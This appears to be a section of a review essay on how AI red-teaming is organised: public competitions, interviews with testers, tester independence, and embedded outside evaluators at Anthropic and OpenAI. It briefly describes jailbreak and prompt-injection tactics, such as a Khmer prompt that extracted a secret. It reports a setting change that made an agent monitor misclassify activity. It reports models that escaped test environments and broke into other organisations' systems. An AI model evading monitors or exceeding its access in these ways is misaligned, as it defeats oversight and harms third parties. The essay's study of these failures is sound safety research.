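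In one of the 2023 challenges, participants tried in 435 conversations to get a model to invent a US law. Shea-Blymyer's prize-winning 2024 report documented nearly the same failure. The change meant that this time the report named the model and the developer revised its model card.

### An exercise open to a whole country

Many of NIST's red-teamers came through a public competition. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how Humane Intelligence ran the red-teaming part of the pilot online and opened it to any US resident aged 18 or over. The organisers particularly invited lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as engineers, and 457 people enrolled. Participants attacked three models in the television, meal and travel scenarios.

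Humane Intelligence held a second exercise in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security, with a US government partner that Kennedy and colleagues do not name. It drew its red team from the 30 highest scorers in the online event. The participants split into two teams and tested office software from four companies, whose features included making videos from text and answering questions about documents. They had to produce failures in six categories of risk and judge whether NIST's Generative AI Profile was a useful guide for finding them.

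Kennedy and colleagues argue that in-house teams are often too uniform and rely too much on the developer's own categories of harm, and that public recruitment can correct both problems. The argument is reasonable, but they support it mainly by describing the exercises. They don't report how many findings were submitted or accepted at the two US events, or list any failures that the developers had missed. Several of the paper's authors also work for the organisers.

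The top 30 were selected for their ability to extract spoilers and bad recipes, which may be weak evidence of how well they would find flaws in office software. Selecting them could also have reduced the variety that open enrolment was meant to bring in, although Kennedy and colleagues report that the team still had a broad range of backgrounds. Reserving a few places for randomly chosen participants would have been an easy precaution.

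### Testing for bias in ten languages

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran an exercise with Humane Intelligence in November and December 2024 to test AI models for cultural bias in Asia. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes two groups of testers. Research institutes in nine countries helped choose 54 experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, who met in Singapore. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online. They chatted with four code-named models, including Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama.

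The scoping was much tighter than at DEF CON. Before the event, the experts started from BBQ, a benchmark of social biases in the United States, listed stereotypes from their own countries, and voted on which kinds mattered most. Indian participants gave caste the highest priority, and participants from five of the nine countries ranked bias based on which part of the country a person comes from among their top three. BBQ has neither category. Vietnamese participants raised age bias against the young rather than the old, because people in Vietnam tend to treat older people with more respect.

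IMDA also asked testers to write as ordinary users would. It advised against requesting a story about a Japanese woman who fails at work because women are less capable. Instead, it recommended posing as someone whose new colleague might soon be pregnant and asking how to raise doubts about keeping her. The second prompt is a better test of everyday use because the model has to detect a prejudice that isn't stated outright.

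Annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 responses flagged by the experts (60 percent) and 1,887 of the 3,104 flagged by the online group (61 percent). Questions about flattering traits worked especially well at drawing out bias, and a developer who checks only for insults could easily miss this kind. For example, models gave biased answers when asked which South Korean province has the prettiest people or which Chinese city is the richest.

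Two of the headline figures need careful interpretation. IMDA reports that 86.1 percent of the successes in the expert event took a single prompt, and takes this as a sign that bias is easy to elicit. But testers earned three points for a success with one prompt and only one point for a success with three, so they had good reason to stop early or start again. IMDA also reports that 69.4 percent of the successes were in regional languages and 30.6 percent in English. Without the number of attempts in each language, these shares cannot be converted into success rates or show that the safeguards were weaker in regional languages. IMDA acknowledges that the testers' command of each language influenced the result.

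Each country had one appointed annotator for responses in its own language, and staff affiliated with IMDA scored the English responses. A local annotator is much more likely than an outsider to recognise a regional insult, but with only one, there is no way to measure how often another speaker of the language would have disagreed.

IMDA removed most of this uncertainty in its next exercise, in January 2026, by changing what counted as success. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that over 80 participants from 14 countries tried to extract secret text from simulated applications in seven challenges. An attempt succeeded only if it obtained the text, so nobody had to judge whether an answer was harmful. This made the exercise narrower, because the same check cannot show whether an answer about a pregnant colleague is prejudiced.

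In one example, a participant needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to get the data in English but got it at once in Khmer, the language of Cambodia. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) gives the prompts from a similar case. The application refused when the tester asked in English for hints about its "beloved expression". It revealed the password when the tester, writing in Khmer, claimed to be learning the language and asked for the word that solves the level. The prompts differ in tactic as well as language, so the case does not isolate the effect of Khmer. Sending the application the same requests many times in each language would isolate that effect.

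### A month of attacks on AI agents

The largest exercise by number of attempts was a competition to attack AI agents, which are systems that can act for a user by sending messages, running code or making payments. Gray Swan ran it from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), anyone in the world could enter. Entrants attacked 22 anonymous models that had simulated tools, and saw immediately whether an attack had worked. Some of the models had not yet been released, so their developers could act on the results before customers had access.

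Participants could attack through the chat window or by indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that the agent would read, such as a web page. They made 1.8 million attempts to elicit 44 harmful behaviours, succeeded 62,000 times, and won $171,800 in prizes (Gray Swan, 2025).

Many of those 62,000 successes are probably variations on an attack that had already worked, so the total overstates the number of different flaws. There were 968 combinations of model and behaviour (22 × 44), so if the attempts and successes had been evenly spread, each combination would have had about 1,860 attempts and 64 successes. The organisers of a later competition removed duplicates, then kept at most nine successful attacks for each combination, which left 2,679 attacks across 41 behaviours (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026). Some combinations had no successful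 attacks.

The same organisers gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and gave the British and American government institutes the full set. They published their testing software but kept most of the attacks private, which is sensible because a public list would help criminals. Without the attacks, however, outsiders can see how often a model failed but cannot check whether its developer already knew about the weakness.

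The competition is now held regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds in late 2025 and early 2026, then in April, June, July and August 2026. Frequent rounds let a developer test whether a repair survives new attacks, which a single event like DEF CON 2023 could not do. They are less useful for measuring progress because the attackers also learn between rounds.

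### Self-selected testers and missing comparisons

The totals from these exercises look comparable until one asks what each organiser counted.

| Exercise | Participants | Attempts or reports | Accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | 6,384 submissions | 2,702 | 42% |
| Singapore experts, 2024 | 54 | 2,209 flagged responses | 1,335 | 60% |
| Singapore online, 2024 | 308 | 3,104 flagged responses | 1,887 | 61% |
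| Agent competition, 2025 | Open worldwide | 1.8 million attempts | 62,000 | 3.4% |

The agent competition has by far the lowest share because it counted every attempt, while the others counted only attempts that testers thought had succeeded. Dividing DEF CON's accepted submissions by all its conversations would have given a share of 15 percent. None of these figures can be used to rank the systems by safety or the testers by skill.

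The testers were also volunteers, and each event attracted a different kind. People who queue at a hacking conference, enrol in a government exercise or compete for cash are more interested in AI than most of the public, and probably have more time. Open enrolment lets more people take part but does not produce a representative sample. It may also miss the most capable attackers, who can earn more elsewhere or would rather keep their methods secret. Institutes helped to select the Singapore experts, but even they had to be free to travel for several days.

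The organisers also do not report what a company's own red team found in the same models in the same number of hours, so a crowd's success does not show that insiders would have failed. The experiments described earlier could vary one condition at a time, but the testers, instructions, prizes and models all changed from one public event to the next.

Organisers could fill part of this gap without recruiting anyone else. Before an event, each developer would give a neutral party a sealed list of the failures it already knew about. Afterwards, judges would compare the list with the crowd's accepted findings and publish how many failures only the developer had listed, how many only the crowd had found, and how many were on both lists. The second count would show what outsiders added. Organisers could also use the overlap to estimate roughly how many flaws both had missed, though, as with any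 two teams, shared blind spots could make the estimate unreliable.

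## What red teamers say in interviews

Records of public exercises don't cover what happens inside a company, where a tester may find a serious flaw and have good reason not to press the issue. Researchers have interviewed testers about this. Interviews can show how people experience the work and how a finding could plausibly get lost, but not how common a problem is, because the people who agree to talk are not a random sample. They also can't show whether a remedy works, since interviewees mostly describe changes they would like to see.

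### Three obstacles in Chinese organisations

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI or do closely related work, such as moderating its output or managing a product. They included company employees, outsourced testers and university researchers. More than half had less than a year's experience, and only two were women. The researchers found some of the interviewees on social networks and asked them to suggest others, so some may have known each other and shared the same complaints.

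Ren and colleagues describe three obstacles. Resistance means that an organisation opposes or delays the changes needed to address a finding. Inertia means that its habits discourage testers from looking hard. "Mediocracy", their word for settling for the minimum, means that the organisation accepts that its system causes harm but removes only the worst cases.

The clearest example of resistance comes from an outsourced tester who worked on weather-prediction software. The team got the system to produce fake disaster reports, which managers at first thought they could use to promote the product on social media. The team also broke into the underlying system and paused the sensors that supplied the AI with data. The defenders couldn't fix the weakness because it was in the system's basic design. The managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win," the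 tester said, meaning the engineers who defend a system and have often built it.

On the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted to another outsourced tester that the blue team should win because this would avoid trouble later. A red team that takes such a hint will report fewer failures than it could have found, so readers of its report will think the system is safer than it is.

Timing explains some of the resistance. Eleven interviewees said red-teaming began only after the software had been built, and four said it came just before release, when a flaw in the basic design is expensive to correct. At a company with an app for trying on clothes and make-up virtually, early test results fell short of the standard for Apple's App Store. Staff joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides, but Apple's standard gave the company a reason to take the results seriously.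 Ren and colleagues count delay as a form of resistance, but they do not trace any single finding through to a late repair.

Mediocracy can turn red-teaming into a routine task. One social media company had a bot that commented on users' posts. Four testers each monitored a share of a keyword list, and their discussions never went beyond it. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the bot would repeat them. Such a list makes results easy to check but limits what testers look for. If the gas supplier's list contained only "gas" and "leak", testers would have no reason to ask about headaches near a boiler.

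An employee of an e-commerce company said the company would not be the least compliant on AI safety, but "we'll aim to be the second least". The employee explained that regulators were unlikely to single it out, and that being the safest would make the product worse for customers.

The evidence for inertia is weaker. One interviewee said that testers who know how a model was trained look for bugs where the training suggests they should be, and so fall into the developers' "defense trap". Another recalled a manager who told testers to use their imagination and avoid strategies already documented online. Both accounts are plausible, but neither interviewee belonged to a company's own red team. The first was a university researcher, and the second was the outside expert on the government chatbot.

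### Harms that testers learned about from users

Testers gave vague answers when Ren and colleagues asked whom they were trying to protect. One said teenagers, another said people who believe things easily, and a third said only the company's customers. Few testers had used any research on users.

Two cases show what such research can add. A company building a therapy chatbot took advice from psychologists, but their standard questionnaires confused or annoyed people when an AI sent them, so the company shortened the questionnaires. In the other case, a tester's team surveyed users and found that older people who had received false information from AI weather or disaster alerts were unlikely to trust the technology again.

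The paper's abstract goes further, saying that subtle risks to vulnerable users stay invisible until after release. The cases don't establish this, because Ren and colleagues don't make clear whether either product had been released when the problem appeared. Some of the therapy chatbot's users were helping to test it. The teams did learn about these harms from users' reactions rather than from their own attacks.

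### Who gets invited and who defines harm

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 26 practitioners, organisers and participants. The interviews it quotes took place between August 2023 and May 2024. The researchers, working for the research institute Data & Society and the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, also observed three public events: DEF CON 2023, a test of chatbots' answers about elections, and an event in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, about uses of AI in Black life. The Alliance helped to host the DEF CON event, so the researchers were partly studying the work of an organisation behind their own report. Most of the names in the report are pseudonyms.

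The interviewees disagreed about whom to invite. Zhì, an expert on AI governance, complained that companies and their contractors recruited people with no training in testing, and asked why anyone should trust the results. Roxana, a physician who also works on machine learning, had the opposite worry, having read papers whose tasks were useless to medicine because no medical expert had helped design them. A student at DEF CON got a generic answer when she asked a model about her small home town in India, a failure that took neither kind of expertise to find.

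Practitioners also told Singh and colleagues that testers who know too little about AI models don't know where to start, while those who know too much tend to stick to familiar failures. This supports the Chinese researcher's account of inertia.

Being invited to red-team does not give testers a say in what counts as harm. Pravin, who works on responsible AI in industry, argued that telling crowdworkers (people paid per task online) what to consider wrong erases their own values. Paras, who was brought into red-teaming from similar work, found a list of known harms useful but noticed that people kept returning to it even when they were free to look for other harms. The testers in China who worked from keyword lists had much less freedom, but the lists could narrow coverage in a similar way.

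Testers' training also affects what they look for. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* reports that 20 of its 22 interviewees, all with a background in computer science, treated red-teaming as a search for prompts that work, and the other two treated it as detecting inappropriate content. Nineteen studied only single prompts, which cannot reveal a harm that develops over a long conversation.

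That study also shows how hard it is to reach testers inside companies. The researchers invited 16 industry practitioners, and only three agreed to an interview, compared with 19 of the other 60 people invited. Those who declined may have been content, busy or bound by confidentiality, so it is hard to know how their accounts would have changed the findings.

### What testers learn about their findings

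David, an expert in auditing algorithms, took part in a company's red-teaming exercise. The developers said they might use the testers' prompts to update the safety filters, and the content policy also seemed open to change, but David never learned whether the company had changed either one. According to Singh and colleagues, companies rarely told consultants what they had done about the problems the consultants found. A company may have fixed a flaw without saying so, but then the person who found it cannot check the fix.

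People inside companies described several ways a finding can stall without anyone deliberately suppressing it. Paras said that colleagues object to basing policy on a single example, so someone has to find more examples and see whether they fit a known type of harm. If they don't, the company needs a new label, and agreeing on one takes a very long time. Measuring one harm also delays work on others.

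Jasmine, who trains models, could change a model's data and objective but couldn't control how customers used it. The people who did control its use often lacked the knowledge to reduce the harm. A finding can therefore reach someone who understands it but can't act on it, or the reverse. Peter, an auditor, thought findings might contribute to fine-tuning, a relatively small adjustment to a trained model, but would not justify spending millions of dollars to retrain one from scratch.

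Volunteers at public events had doubts too. Zuri, a student at DEF CON, liked the idea of giving more people influence over AI but worried that the companies were mainly collecting data and making themselves look good. A participant in Tulsa found the event too advanced for beginners and compared it to giving caviar to a baby. Others valued what they learned about AI, which is a benefit even if developers don't fix anything.

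Testers in both studies doubted that their work would change the product, but for different reasons. The Chinese testers described pressure to stop or go easy on the defenders, while the testers Singh and colleagues quote mostly described silence and slow procedures. This may not reflect a difference between countries, because the two strongest accounts of pressure came from outsourced testers, whose employers had clients to keep happy, and the researchers asked different questions. Within China, two university researchers said that testers in their position report findings directly to regulators, while companies largely avoid doing so.

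Confidentiality agreements meant to protect a company's unreleased work can also keep findings from the company itself. Singh and colleagues report that contracted testers often decided not to raise a safety issue with the company that had hired them, because discussing it publicly afterward might breach the agreement.

### Managers' reasons for narrowing the search

Managers sometimes limit red-teaming for practical reasons rather than to avoid bad news. Deng and colleagues note that red-teaming in industry competes for time and attention within product release cycles. Jasmine's team did a full exercise only for major releases, because repeating it for every change of settings would be very expensive and would slow down experiments. This is a reasonable use of scarce testers, but an update can introduce failures, as the medical exercise by Chang and colleagues showed. Rerunning a fixed set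 of prompts after each update would catch some of these failures cheaply.

Several practitioners defended late testing, which Ren and colleagues treat as an obstacle. Pravin preferred to test late because the product's use and context are clear by then. Will, who works in cybersecurity, said that red-teaming should follow other assessments because it is meant to find what they missed. Ren and colleagues would instead start at the design stage and include research on users. An organisation can do both, by questioning the design before anyone builds it and attacking the finished product later. David wanted a further stage after release to study how the product affects people. None of these interview studies compares products tested early with products tested late, so the case for starting earlier rests on the plausible argument that early changes cost less.

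The Chinese manager who ruled out documented strategies also had a practical reason. Paying people to rediscover a known flaw is wasteful, and the manager assumed engineers would already have fixed anything published online. That assumption needs checking, because a published attack is one of the first things an unskilled attacker will try. Software could repeat known attacks and leave people free to look for new ones. Of the 15 testers whom Ren and colleagues asked about automated tools, 11 had high hopes for them but did not rely on the ones available. Newer tools such as OpenAI's GPT-Red may have changed some minds since then.

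### Low standing, low pay and distress

Testers with little standing in a company will find it harder to insist on their findings. In one Chinese government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. These testers had far less authority than NIST recommends.

Pay affects how well red teamers search for failures. Ryan, who works on AI security, told Singh and colleagues that crowdworkers want to hurry up and get paid. Researchers at Anthropic had found some crowdworkers reusing a template that asked for insulting terms and changing only the target and the first letter, which adds little coverage. Emma, an academic whom several companies had hired, found the work rewarding and learned from each model, but said she did not depend on it for a living.

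The work can also be distressing. Most of the Chinese testers' employers offered no formal psychological support, and one tester said that staff were responsible for their own mental health. One woman in the study described how her managers gradually shifted the testing of AI-generated pornography to women. Men who found it distressing had moved to other work or left, and managers considered women more stable and less likely to quit. Ren and colleagues conclude that exposure to harmful material falls disproportionately on people with little power. The woman's account raises a serious concern about one workplace, but the study included only two women, too few to establish how widespread the practice is.

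*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) draws on research into professions with similar strains and suggests routines that help testers step out of the roles they play. It also warns that lasting improvement is difficult because of insecure contracts, limited healthcare and a lack of open discussion, possibly due to confidentiality agreements. These agreements may therefore leave testers to cope alone, as well as keep some of their findings from the company.

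Crowdworkers may not know what they are agreeing to. *Locating Risk* (2025) reports interviews with 23 people who design online tasks such as labelling violent content or simulating harmful behaviour for a red team. These designers had no standard procedure for warning workers or obtaining their consent. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) followed with design sessions involving 15 task designers, 11 workers and three representatives of the platforms that connect them. The three groups had different expectations about how to tell workers about the risks.

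## Evidence on independence from the build team

Two of the outsourced testers whom Ren and colleagues interviewed in China worked outside the build team, but their bosses still wanted the engineers defending the system to win. Working for another company does not by itself make a tester independent, because a tester can be independent in some ways and not in others.

### Five parts of independence

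Five questions cover most of the differences between arrangements:

- Who employs and pays the testers?
- Who decides what they test and how?
- Who gives them access to the system, and who can take it away?
- Who decides whether they may publish?
- Who can overrule them?

Testers can be overruled by changing their report or by releasing the system despite it. Only changing the report takes away their independence, because the release decision is usually someone else's job, although NIST wants some challengers to have power over the design too. The table gives the usual answers to the questions for four common arrangements, but a contract or a law could change any answer.

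| | Tester in the build team | Separate internal team | Paid contractor | Government or non-profit evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Developer, through the build team's manager | Developer, through another manager | Developer, as a client | Government, donors or sometimes developers |
| Scope | Build team | The team's own head or executives | The contract | Evaluator, within the access it gets |
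| Access | Immediate and wide | Wide, sometimes on request | What the contract allows | What the developer allows |
| Publication | Developer decides | Developer decides | Usually needs the client's consent | Evaluator decides, often within an agreement |
| Power to change the report | Build team's manager | Executives | Client can press for changes | Ideally nobody outside the evaluator |

If the company that built the gas supplier's assistant moves its testers into a separate internal team, the testers get a new manager, but the company still controls all five parts. If it hires a contractor instead, the testers have a different employer but may see less of the system, and the company can still choose another contractor next time.

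Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, add two practical conditions: evaluators must be able to run and repeat their tests, and to keep doing so as new models appear. They cite a 2025 exercise in which several governments' AI safety institutes tested AI agents together. Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and helped with the analysis. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running the models itself. The Kenyan researchers therefore influenced what the exercise tested, but may not have been able to check the results on their own.

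Adan and colleagues also examined twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa. Evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computers, funding or model access behind them had at most partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers counted the ability to sustain testing as part of independence. It is still a useful warning that choosing the questions does little for testers who cannot run the test again.

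### Reasons for distance and reasons for closeness

People who build a system tend to test for the problems they had in mind when they built it. If the assistant's engineers assumed that customers mention a leak in their first sentence, their test messages will probably do the same. An outsider who doesn't know of that assumption is more likely to write messages that don't fit it. Builders also have deadlines, and a serious finding makes more work for their colleagues, which can discourage even honest builders from looking for one. Psychological research by Bazerman and others suggests that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot remain impartial even if they try.

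People who work separately can still share assumptions. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked independently but made some of the same mistakes. An outside red team recruited from the same profession as the build team may likewise have many of the same blind spots.

The case for closeness is that insiders know the system better and can test it earlier. An engineer on the build team may know that the assistant shortens long messages before reading them, and so think to put the leak at the end of a long complaint. An outsider could take days to discover this. Insiders can also test unfinished versions, when changes are easier to make, and try a fix the same afternoon. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that the company uses its safety evaluations to decide whether a model is ready, which safeguards to add and what the next round of safety training should focus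 on. An evaluator who arrives a week before launch may influence the safeguards but is too late to influence most of the training.

These arguments are compatible because the case for distance is mostly about who pays and judges the testers, and the case for closeness is mostly about what they can see and when. An organisation could give testers insider access to the system without letting the build team control the testers' pay or report.

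### When auditors no longer depended on the plants they audited

The best evidence on the effects of pay and pressure comes from pollution audits in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with Gujarat's environmental regulator, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which visited three times to measure pollutants in their air and water. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. On paper, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that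 price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues kept 240 under the existing system and randomly placed 233 under a new one with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900, whatever the report said.
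- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

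Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the college staff to a sample of plants under the old system, where the auditors did not know that anyone might check their work. The table shows the approximate rates implied by the researchers' estimates.

| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
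| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. It also made favourable reports more reliable for regulators. Of the readings that auditors reported as within the limit, at least a third were really above it under the old system (29/85), compared with about one in thirteen under the new one (5/67).

Under the old system, auditors also reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit. For particles such as soot and dust, 73 percent of their readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with only 19 percent of the back-check readings. A reading in that range meets the limit without looking implausibly low. Under the new system, the auditors' share fell to 39 percent, but the back-check share was 14 percent, so some auditors were probably still adjusting their figures.

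Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' reports under the two systems and found that the firms reported higher pollution under the new one. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. They probably expected the regulator to act on accurate reports, since it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment.

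The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They give good reasons to think the changes depend on each other. A plant could bribe an auditor on a flat fee if there were no back-checks, and an auditor known for leniency would still get more work without random assignment. The Gujarat experiment is therefore not evidence that paying a red team a flat fee is enough when the developer still chooses the team.

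### How far the result applies to red teams

The experiment is strong evidence about whether testers report what they know, but weak evidence about whether they can find unknown problems. The auditors in Gujarat had a fixed list of pollutants, standard instruments and a legal limit for each pollutant, while red teams have no such list. If a red team reports no flaw, it may have hidden one, missed one or never looked in the right place.

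Back-checks are harder to use for the same reason. Another tester can easily repeat a reported attack, which exposes invented or exaggerated failures. But a developer's influence is more likely to lead testers to omit failures. To catch an omission, a second team would have to search the system again, and it could honestly miss the same flaw.

An organiser could get around part of this problem by planting flaws. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the worker reports it. The gas supplier could have an engineer add ten flaws to a test copy of the assistant. If the red team worked for a week and reported only two of them, the supplier would know the team was either searching badly or not reporting everything. This would only test for the kinds of flaw the engineer thought to plant.

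Random assignment also requires a pool of qualified testers. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, and certified firms could do much the same work. But few organisations can examine the most advanced AI models, and one that specialises in biology cannot simply replace one that specialises in hacking.

The finding probably applies best to contractors whose clients choose them, pay them and can drop them. The accounts from China suggest that some red teams face this kind of pressure, but nobody has measured how many findings it suppresses. There is no reason to expect changing the incentives would reduce the omissions by the same 80 percent.

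### Outside testers inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators have mostly tested AI models before release through a programming interface, without seeing the developer's internal systems. Since March 2026, a few have worked inside the developers' offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls these arrangements embedded assessments and describes two early examples.

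In March 2026 one employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring system. The system is meant to catch harmful behaviour by AI agents that the company uses in its own work. METR found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one case, changing a single software setting made the system misclassify the agents' activity, so the monitors were much less likely to examine it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

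This is the clearest case of an outside tester finding something that a developer's own staff had overlooked. It supports using testers from other organisations, and also giving them close access, since this tester could hardly have found the flaw through a chat window. However, it does not show that the tester's independence made the difference, because an Anthropic employee with three free weeks and instructions to break the monitoring might have found the same weaknesses.

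The second assessment followed a security breach in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating how the models had behaved. They could ask how OpenAI had put together the data they were analysing, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first had gaps. But they could not query the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

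| | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, July and August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One person from METR | METR and Redwood Research |
| Time | Three weeks | Six days on site |
| Purpose | Find weaknesses in monitoring | Investigate a known incident |
| Main limit | Covered only part of the monitoring | No access to the model or direct access to infrastructure data |

The two assessments had different purposes, so their results cannot show which company is safer or which arrangement works better. But they are evidence that working in the developer's office does not guarantee evaluators full access. At OpenAI, the evaluators knew what had gone wrong, which should have made the search easier, but they had less time and could not run the most obvious test.

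Neither assessment measured how often inside and outside testers agree. A count of new weaknesses leaves out those that both sides would have found and those that only the company's staff knew about. Published examples may also overrepresent disagreement, and so make internal teams look worse than they are, because an outsider who confirms a company's own list has less to write about than one who finds a weakness missing from it.

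Agreement between inside and outside testers would also be useful evidence, provided the outsiders could have reached a different conclusion. In Gujarat, when an auditor's report and a back-check both found a plant within the pollution limit, the two together were stronger evidence than either alone, because the college staff who did the back-check took their own measurements and had no reason to please the plant. Agreement shows much less if an outside evaluator only reviews tests that the developer chose and ran. A fair comparison would give inside and outside testers the same systems, access and hours.

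Insiders' knowledge has not been enough to prevent failures either. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which models in its own cybersecurity tests reached the internet through misconfigured test environments and gained access to other organisations' systems. According to Charnock and colleagues, the incidents at first went undetected. This is evidence against relying on internal teams alone, but it does not prove that outsiders would have noticed the mistakes in time.

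### What developers keep control of

Developers have reasons to limit what outside evaluators see. Evaluators may come across trade secrets or overhear plans unrelated to their work, and some may later join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervision, company-managed devices and a waiting period before evaluators can work for a rival. Senior American bank examiners must similarly wait a year before taking paid work from certain banks they have supervised.

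However, some protections for the developer would weaken the evidence. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes. If developers withdrew whenever the results were bad, the public would see only good results, even if every published report were honest. The paper's main recommendations are better: the evaluator should keep editorial control, the developer should be able to remove only sensitive information, and the evaluator should say whether any removal affects the conclusions.

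In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month the company published four areas it wanted outsiders to examine and seven principles for their work, including time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A limited delay is reasonable because publishing an unfixed weakness can help attackers, but without a limit a company could delay an embarrassing report indefinitely.

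In November OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would become embedded assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who said the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. At Apollo Research, one of the four, assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list.

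OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the list. The critics are right that assessors have less access than employees, but they still have more than outside evaluators usually get, and METR's work at Anthropic suggests that even partial access can be valuable. The approval rule is a particular problem because an employee with a serious concern may not want the company to know about the conversation.

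### Governments also need permission

The UK's AI Security Institute shows that an evaluator can have its own funding and still depend on developers for access to their models. The British government set it up in 2023, and Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Leading developers have let the institute test models before release, but only voluntarily.

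That access came into doubt in September 2026. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies". The stated aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

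Anthropic had already kept an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute. In its announcement, Anthropic said that only certain US organisations had access and that it was working with the government to include more American and foreign partners. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico on the White House request, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Neither company replied to ITPro before it published its report, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

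On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US administration had reversed the request, so American developers could again give the institute models before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) adds that neither company immediately responded to questions. The institute still needs each developer's consent to test its models, and the episode showed that another government can interfere even when a developer might be willing.

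The United States also has a voluntary testing arrangement. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered it in June 2026 and that the White House had completed it by early August. Officials use classified tests to measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. If a participating developer's model is capable enough, they ask the developer to give the government access for up to 30 days before the first "trusted partners" receive it.

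The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises letting the director of the National Security Agency help set the standard and also decide which models meet it. No outside expert can catch a mistake in either step. The federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on money from AI developers. This would make the assessors more independent of developers, but less so of the government, since the centres already work for the same agencies. Secrecy makes sense for tests that could teach people how to attack computers, but outsiders would struggle to judge the results under either arrangement.

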